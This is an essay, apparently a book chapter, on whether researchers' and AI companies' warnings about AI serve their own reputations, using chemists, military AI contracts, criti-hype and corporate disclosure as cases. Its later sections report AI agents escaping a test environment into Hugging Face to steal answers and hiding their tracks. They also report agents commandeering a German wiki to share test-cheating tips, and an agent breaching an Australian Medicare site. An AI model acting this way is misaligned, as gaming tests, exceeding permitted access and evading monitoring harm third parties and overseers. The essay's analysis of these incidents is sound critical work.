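In June 1925 the United States and other countries signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteria in war. That August more than 1,000 members of the American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles, declared the ban a menace to humanity and to their country's safety, according to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925). They considered gas more humane than older ways of fighting and complained that ratifying the treaty would hamper research for national defence. The society then lobbied the Senate against the protocol. Senators had approved an earlier ban on gas by 72 votes to none in 1922, but in December 1926 the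 government withdrew the protocol because it could not win the two-thirds majority it needed. Veterans' groups helped the chemists, and so did the administration by doing little to promote the treaty.

Many chemists probably believed what they said about humane weapons. British figures from the war suggested that only about 3 percent of gas casualties died, though historians now dispute this. But chemists also had a lot to lose. The war had brought their field money and prestige, and at least 500 members of the society had served in the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was struggling to survive in peacetime. According to The New Atlantis, chemists argued that gas research could have peaceful uses and so deserved continued public support.

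Endorsing the treaty would have protected chemistry's reputation, because the public had turned against gas and critics were accusing chemists of ignoring their moral responsibilities. But protecting the field's funding required opposing the treaty, and the society opposed it.

The letter's claim fits a later generation of chemists better. Price (1974), a former president of the society, told a senator that the society had reversed its position in 1970 and had called in 1973 for ratification without reservations. The United States ratified the treaty in 1975. But President Nixon was already asking the Senate to ratify it by 1970, so the chemists were following their government. In 2015 few AI researchers depended on money for autonomous weapons. The chemists' record suggests that AI researchers' support for a ban might weaken if more of them came to depend on it.

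### Military money and the people who refused it

The essay in The Conversation objected more bluntly that if military applications tarnish a field, "then AI was born tarnished", because Alan Turing, one of its founders, had built machines to break enemy codes in the Second World War. It added that the internet also had military origins and that civilians had benefited enormously from both technologies. The author declined to sign, preferring that AI researchers work on making weapons obey the laws of war.

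A field's origins do not bind the people who join it later. The American Chemical Society changed its mind about gas, and an AI researcher can refuse to build weapons regardless of who paid for the field's early work. But if the public had tolerated decades of military funding, it is unclear why it would turn against AI now, as the signatories predicted. Perhaps it would because people had never seen a machine decide whom to kill, but the signatories gave no evidence either way.

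Some researchers refused military money long before anyone organized a letter. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada, partly because he was reluctant to take funding from the Pentagon, which then paid for much of America's AI research. In 2018 about a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands more signed a petition. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, and that the contract would damage its brand and make it harder to hire people.

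The petition shows the same mixture of conscience and concern for reputation as the 2015 letter, though the reputation was one company's. The resignations are better evidence of conscience, because those who resigned bore the whole loss themselves. Still, AI engineers were in great demand, so most could probably find another job quickly. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons.

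That July the Future of Life Institute published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,000 people signed it, along with over 150 companies and organizations, including Google DeepMind. The pledge went further than the letter, in which researchers had asked governments to restrict armies but promised nothing themselves. But nobody could enforce the pledge, and most of the people who signed it had no plans to build weapons.

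In February 2025 Google withdrew its own promise about weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed both the letter and the pledge. He co-wrote the blog post accompanying the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. This did not break his pledge, since most military AI does not choose and kill targets by itself. The change fits what one would expect from the chemists' history, but the war in Ukraine had also given people sincere reasons to think differently about defence.

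### Anthropic's refusal

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In a company statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

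The signatories of the 2015 letter feared that autonomous weapons would work well and spread everywhere, whereas Amodei objected that they did not yet work well enough. His objection therefore weakens as AI improves, while theirs grows stronger. He also did not base his objection on the reputation of AI research.

The Pentagon denied that it wanted weapons that operate without human involvement. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called access for all lawful purposes "a simple, common-sense request", Security Management reported. On this account, the two sides disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about whether a supplier may tell the military how to use its product.

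Anthropic's refusal put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Pentagon had already threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", and did so on 4 March, barring contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work (Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic, so the military still had a leading supplier.

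In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

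Anthropic claimed in a lawsuit that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation. It had reason to emphasize its losses there, and its public stand on principle may also have attracted customers and recruits. Even so, the company refused after the Pentagon had told it what might happen. Because the military wanted it as a supplier, it had more to lose by condemning autonomous weapons than the researchers who signed a letter.

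### The treaty

Tegmark, whose institute had helped organize the letter, responded to the Pentagon's ultimatum by saying that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to set the limits. International efforts to set such limits have made little progress since 2015.

The 128 countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. A campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final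 report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

The biologists' 1974 moratorium took effect at once because the people who asked for it were the ones who had to stop. AI researchers asked for a restriction on armies, which spared their own work but left the decision to governments that wanted the weapons. In Geneva those governments agreed only that experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting "an instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while Tegmark called it an "empty agreement".

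## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe serve the people who give them

The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted governments to stop armies from misusing AI. Since then, executives and researchers at AI companies have warned that their own products might kill everyone. These warnings seem unlikely to protect the field's reputation, and some critics think they are a form of advertising.

The critics claim that warnings benefit the field because frightening predictions attract money and attention. In the second section's model, this would make w, the harm a warning does to the field, negative.

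### From power to promotion

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. His main targets were outside critics who believed companies' boasts and recast them as dangers. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites Vinsel for the point that critics, as well as developers, describe AI in magical or superhuman terms. By 2026, writers were using the word for the companies' own warnings. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

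Critics argue that warnings of AI catastrophe are promotion. They reason that anyone who says AI could wipe out humanity is also saying that it is, or soon will be, immensely powerful. Investors and customers pay for powerful technology, and journalists and politicians listen to the people who control it, so such warnings bring people who work in AI money and status.

Serazio writes that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than "an extinction-level technology". Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction mean to say that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such predictions generate press coverage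 and impress investors.

The critics are right that a warning of extinction can frighten the public without driving investors away. Showing that a product is powerful does not always help sell it. A drug company, for example, would not sell more pills by announcing that they might kill the people who took them. But patients can avoid that danger by refusing the pills, whereas investors who sell their shares in an AI company are in just as much danger of extinction as before.

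The conclusion is weaker, because people often benefit from saying things they would have said anyway. Serazio allows for this. He thinks the risks can be real and that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That is probably true, but it leaves open why people give the warnings. Seymour goes further and calls extinction a fantasy, but he cannot establish that by showing who profits from the idea.

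Someone who warned of catastrophe only to promote AI would avoid serious losses and offer little that outsiders could check. People with nothing to sell would have no reason to give the same warnings. The warnings since 2019 vary a good deal in these respects.

### GPT-2 and the statement on extinction

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in plausible English, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had helped develop GPT-2 as OpenAI's vice president of research, according to an interview published by The Singju Post (2025). OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

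Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It did get publicity, as journalists wrote about a machine too dangerous to release. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company, though it may simply have been impressed by the technology. Withholding the full model made OpenAI's claims harder to check, as the promotion theory would predict. But OpenAI also named specific misuses and later admitted that it had found little evidence of them, which did not make the model look more powerful.

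By 2023 people in AI were warning about extinction. In March Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI systems. Musk started an AI company of his own that year and stood to gain if his rivals paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio. The statement, quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

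The May statement fits the promotion theory better than the March letter. It contained no mechanism, evidence or specific request, so an executive could sign it without giving up anything. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment have followed that spring's warnings. But ChatGPT had appeared only months earlier, and its success would have attracted investors without the warnings.

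### Pacing the Frontier

The 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* made a more specific request, asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement said that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

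More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the day after it appeared. They included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so it was not a revolt by employees against their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

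About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. These figures come from a rough count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company, so its employees had the most to gain from a reputation for caution. They may also have joined because they were already worried.

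The signatories risked little by signing, because the statement did not yet ask any company to slow down. But its wording made AI sound less powerful than it could have. It never mentioned extinction, and it began by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" and objected that the phrase "to realize AI's potential" presented AI as a good thing that only needed a little extra care. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because fewer people would have signed a stronger statement. Berg's group had weakened its 1974 letter for the same reason. Such mild wording suggests a wish to keep the support of colleagues and employers more than a wish to impress investors.

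One signatory, the programmer Robert O'Callahan, rejects the charge of hype in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He says he signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative would frighten them. His knowledge of his friends is some evidence of their sincerity, but he and the critics are both guessing at each other's motives.

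### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

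Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right about what they believed. He put the risk at ">10% within the next decade", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), though many people repeated the figure as 10 percent. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that he considered the risk from current systems low. His estimate was a personal judgment and was not derived from data.

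Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Ten weeks later the company went public, and its seven co-founders were then worth about $20 billion each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026).

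Coxon's sacrifice was real but incomplete, because he still owned a stake in OpenAI that might become more valuable if people thought AI was more powerful. His post also drew more than 115 million views and made him famous, which some people would value more than a block of shares. But someone trying to raise OpenAI's share price would not normally accuse the company of acting irresponsibly.

Coxon also told Mills that he worried about what pressure might make Anthropic do in future, but that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That admission weakens his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly, but it also makes him more believable, because someone who only wanted to alarm people would have left it out.

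Hubinger, who kept his job, thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. This looks like a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. Saying that AI could kill everyone might make Anthropic's products sound powerful, but admitting that the company did not know how to control such an AI would not make them sound better.

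There is little evidence that the warnings hurt Anthropic. Its share sale in November raised more than $80 billion, the most ever, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Investors may have taken the warnings as proof of Anthropic's power, or ignored them and looked at its revenue.

### What outsiders could check

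Jones complains that Coxon offered no evidence and that journalists did not ask for any. The complaint is fair when applied to Coxon's forecast, because nobody can verify in advance that humanity will die out. Jones also says there is no evidence that AI can recursively improve itself, with models building better models that then build even better ones.

There was evidence that part of this had begun. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. In the autumn, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).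 But people were still directing the research, and neither finding shows that models can design their successors by themselves.

In the most alarming incident of the summer, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion, and it had no reason to invent one to advertise another company's product. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the police before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

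*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions to stay off the web and tried to cover their tracks. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) concludes from the summer's reports that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. The break-in showed that models can ignore instructions and attack real targets, which critics could previously dismiss as science fiction. The predictions of extinction require a model that could defeat every attempt to stop it, which the break-in did not show.

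Thais defines AI hype as any claim about AI's performance or abilities that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. By that standard, in September 2026 it was not hype to claim that AI agents can break into companies, but it was hype to give a confident date for the end of humanity. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing the speaker's motives.

### Whether people with nothing to sell agree

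The history does not support Philip Ball's description, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, of the extinction story as one the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. In 2009 the warnings came mostly from outside the field, and the AAAI panel wanted to calm them. Russell and Krueger were worried long before there was a large industry to promote. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, although he was already in the AI field.

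Outsiders have also asked for measures that no company would want as advertising, because a company cannot sell what the law forbids. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories included Nobel laureates, religious leaders and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime.

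These people have interests too, since politicians need attention and campaign groups need donations. More importantly, some of them relied on the insiders. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Sanders supported his proposal by saying that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. If outsiders are worried only because Coxon and Hubinger are, their agreement adds little evidence. Russell's arguments are a better check, because he developed them himself.

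### Rules that favour established companies

Some critics believe AI companies warn the public to get rules that hurt their competitors. This charge differs from the charge of hype because a company could want such rules even if warnings didn't increase its sales. Jones calls this strategy regulatory capture, meaning legislation that raises costs for rivals. A $20 million safety test, for example, would hardly affect a company with $20 billion in revenue but might force a small start-up to close.

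Amodei is an obvious target for the charge that such warnings are self-serving, because he has repeatedly asked for regulation, including in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In November 2026 he proposed that companies assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Some of these duties would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI technology, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

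Another of his proposals would hurt Anthropic. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This would restrict the leading company and give those close behind time to catch up, whereas a rule that slowed every company equally would keep the leader ahead. An executive who wanted only to protect a lead would be unlikely to propose this restriction.

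Asking for regulation also reveals little about motives. A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, as Axios explains. An executive who sincerely wanted to slow down would therefore ask the government to make every company do it, but so might one who wanted to keep competitors out. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools and did not specify any rules, so nobody can say which companies it would favour.

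### Distraction from present harms

Seymour, Marx and Jones also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as copyright infringement, bias and damage to the environment. If so, companies would have a clear reason to encourage such talk, because people can sue a company for copying their books but can't claim damages for a catastrophe that has not happened. The prediction in the second section was that a field protecting its reputation would warn most about harms that outsiders could trace to it, whereas on this view companies choose a distant danger because nobody can yet blame them for it.

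In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and that people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. This would be a problem even if the public could give enough attention to every kind of harm.

The distraction charge is correct only if concern about one danger reduces concern about another. Psychologists have tested this in experiments, but the politics of 2026 already gives some reason to doubt it. Coxon's warning helped Sanders argue for restrictions on the whole industry, and Leigh Phillips wants unions and the state to confront AI's dangers together. People who are suspicious of AI companies for one reason may be more willing to believe other complaints about them.

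### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

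The delay was an action rather than a signature, and Anthropic could lose customers if a competitor released a better model first. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

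Six weeks can shrink to a few days of delay because pretraining is only one part of AI research, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, the delay provides less than one percent of that time.

Another of Anthropic's measures may achieve more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop others. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because they used the AI Futures Project's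 model, their result does not independently confirm the group's estimate, and nobody can yet test the model against events.

A delay of a few days looks like a publicity gesture, and investors evidently did not think it would seriously damage the business. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A rise of that size adds $1.6 billion to a $20 billion stake. *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the founders had each sold about $280 million of stock at the public offering, but most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

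But the AI Futures Project measured something other than Amodei's main reason for the delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the public would be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. Outsiders can judge this only if the company's evaluators can examine what changed. The forecasters also want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so they were likely to find anything short of that inadequate, though they called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction.

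### What the promotion theory explains

The promotion theory explains why companies can endorse alarming statements without losing investors, and why executives often combine warnings with promises. Amodei's November essay describes AI's benefits for medicine and poverty reduction before turning to its risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this habit frustrating because Amodei asserts that AI can turn out well instead of arguing for it. The theory also explains why companies prefer general warnings to ones that would require them to stop.

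The idea that predictions of extinction help sell AI does not explain why other companies that profit from AI dislike them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for example, has complained that they hurt the industry. Companies also do not seem to rely on fear in their paid advertising. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. He could answer that the warnings are meant for investors rather than customers, but Huang also needs investors and still objects to the warnings.

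Warnings more plausibly help some companies stand out from others. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they had heard of something responsible it did, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. On this account, Anthropic gains a reputation for being careful with a dangerous technology, which helps it only if people believe the technology is dangerous. Nvidia sells chips to careful and careless companies alike, so the warnings bring it only bad publicity. Wanting that reputation also gives Anthropic a reason to take real precautions, but only if recruits and customers can tell them from token ones.

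## How AI companies' concern for their image affects what researchers disclose

Recruits and customers learn about an AI company's precautions mainly from the company. They depend on it even more for information about its failures, because it employs the people who study its models and keeps the records of what those models did. If its researchers find something embarrassing, the company can often decide whether anyone else hears about it.

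A scientific field cannot control what its researchers publish the way a company can. Berg could persuade other biologists to observe a moratorium, but he could not fire them for ignoring it or have a lawyer read their papers. Each researcher also bears only a small share of the damage to a field's reputation, whereas a company bears all the damage to its own and can pay lawyers and communications staff to prevent it. Companies are therefore likely to guard their image more consistently than fields do. This does not always mean disclosing less, because customers and regulators may punish a company more for concealing a mistake than for making it.

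### Review before publication

In 2020 Google began asking its scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects. These included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

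Managers sometimes intervened shortly before publication. One told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on software that recommends videos and articles, but added that they need not hide the real challenges. A draft had warned that such software can promote disinformation and unfair results and lead to political polarization. The published version said that it can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Another paper reported that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. After company reviews, the researchers removed a passage on how this might break the law.

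Any employer might have asked for the second change. Lawyers have good reason to object when computer scientists write that their company's products may be illegal, and Google still let the researchers publish the finding. The first change is harder to defend because it replaced a list of dangers with a list of benefits, and readers could not know about the replacement. Google declined to comment on the policy. Jeff Dean, a Google senior vice president, had said that month that the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the past year.

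Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on how AI that imitates human language could disadvantage marginalized groups. Gebru says Google fired her for questioning an order not to publish it, and Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, objected that the paper dwelled on possible harms and ignored efforts to address them. An independent reviewer might have made the same criticism, but this one came from the company that employed her. Insurance Journal could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, so the edited drafts are better evidence about that policy than her departure is.

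OpenAI's economists had a similar dispute in 2025. When Tom Cunningham left that September, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's negative effects. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the head of economic research reported to Chris Lehane, who led the company's political strategy. The team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

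OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects. Outsiders have not seen the findings that the company allegedly held back, so they can't tell whether executives suppressed good research or rejected weak studies. But the people who decided worked for the executive whose job was to win over politicians, so even an honest rejection would look suspicious.

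A company can mislead the public by withholding unfavourable studies, even if everything it publishes is true. Suppose its researchers complete 20 studies, and half reflect badly on its products. If it publishes all ten favourable studies and four of the others, 71 percent of the published studies are favourable. Readers could correct for this only if they knew how many studies the company had withheld.

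Review can also wear researchers down even when no one forbids a paper. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024 because the constraints on publishing had "become too much". He said OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important.

### Contracts and careers

Some employees hold back even when nobody asks them to. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He described no order or threat and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and had other reasons to retire. His explanation suggests that loyalty or courtesy can keep a researcher from speaking, and outsiders would not hear of such a case unless the researcher left and talked about it.

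In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could have taken a former employee's silence for approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and safety, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. The company then released former employees from the agreement.

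In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems, had little obligation to share it, and had strong financial reasons not to. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

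Six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names. When *Pacing the Frontier* appeared two years later, fewer than a quarter of its signatories did. The first group is too small for a firm comparison, but fear of employers would explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked governments to act, whereas the earlier letter asked companies to give up some of their power over their staff.

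Employees who disagree with a company may also leave. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI, only about 16 remained that August. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". Their departures freed them to speak, but left the company with fewer people inclined to notice a problem or insist on publishing it.

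### What chief executives say in private

Stuart Russell says that AI companies' chief executives also hold back in public. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he says that nearly all the leading ones have admitted an enormous risk to humanity, but that in private they say, "I wish I could stop". He says only Dario Amodei has said so publicly. According to Russell, another thought the best realistic outcome was a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate AI.

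If executives warned of catastrophe mainly to promote their products, they would have little reason to sound more frightened in private. Russell's account is therefore evidence against the claim that the warnings are mainly promotion, and it suggests that executives tone down their public warnings out of concern for their image. But he named only Amodei, and he has campaigned on this subject for years. Executives may also adjust what they say to please him, since telling a famous critic that they would stop if they could makes them seem conscientious even if they carry on.

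### How the wiki incident came out

In the spring of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. For about two months they used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests OpenAI was giving them. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and now received roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the public. Outside researchers found the posts by searching the open web (Stan, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, 2026) and published their findings on 4 September.

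*Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI said that day that it was investigating. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it to themselves while executives dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI denies that any of its lawyers did this, but the employees had accused executives.

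On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said the wiki was another example of a problem it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. This argument has some merit. No American law required a report, and the European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it had received the report.

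After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If it already knew about the wiki, it cannot blame its silence on the lack of a reporting standard, because Ryan and Casar had asked it directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, infers that it did know. He cites visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the agents' activity stopped, which he dates to before the break-in.

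### Ninety-seven days before Australians heard

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved files that were not public. Australians learned of the breach about 97 days later, when their government revealed it (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 24 September). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

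Documents released in November show how long each stage of the delay lasted. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. The company waited another 29 days before writing to the agency responsible. Its email arrived in the middle of the night at a public address for reporting security flaws, and nobody there noticed it for nearly 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned about five days later.

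OpenAI's concern for its image could explain the 29 days, but so could careful checking. That concern cannot explain the first 54 days unless the company already knew more than the documents show. A more worrying explanation for that part of the delay is that OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing. The government also had an image to protect, and its staff worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

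### What OpenAI published about itself

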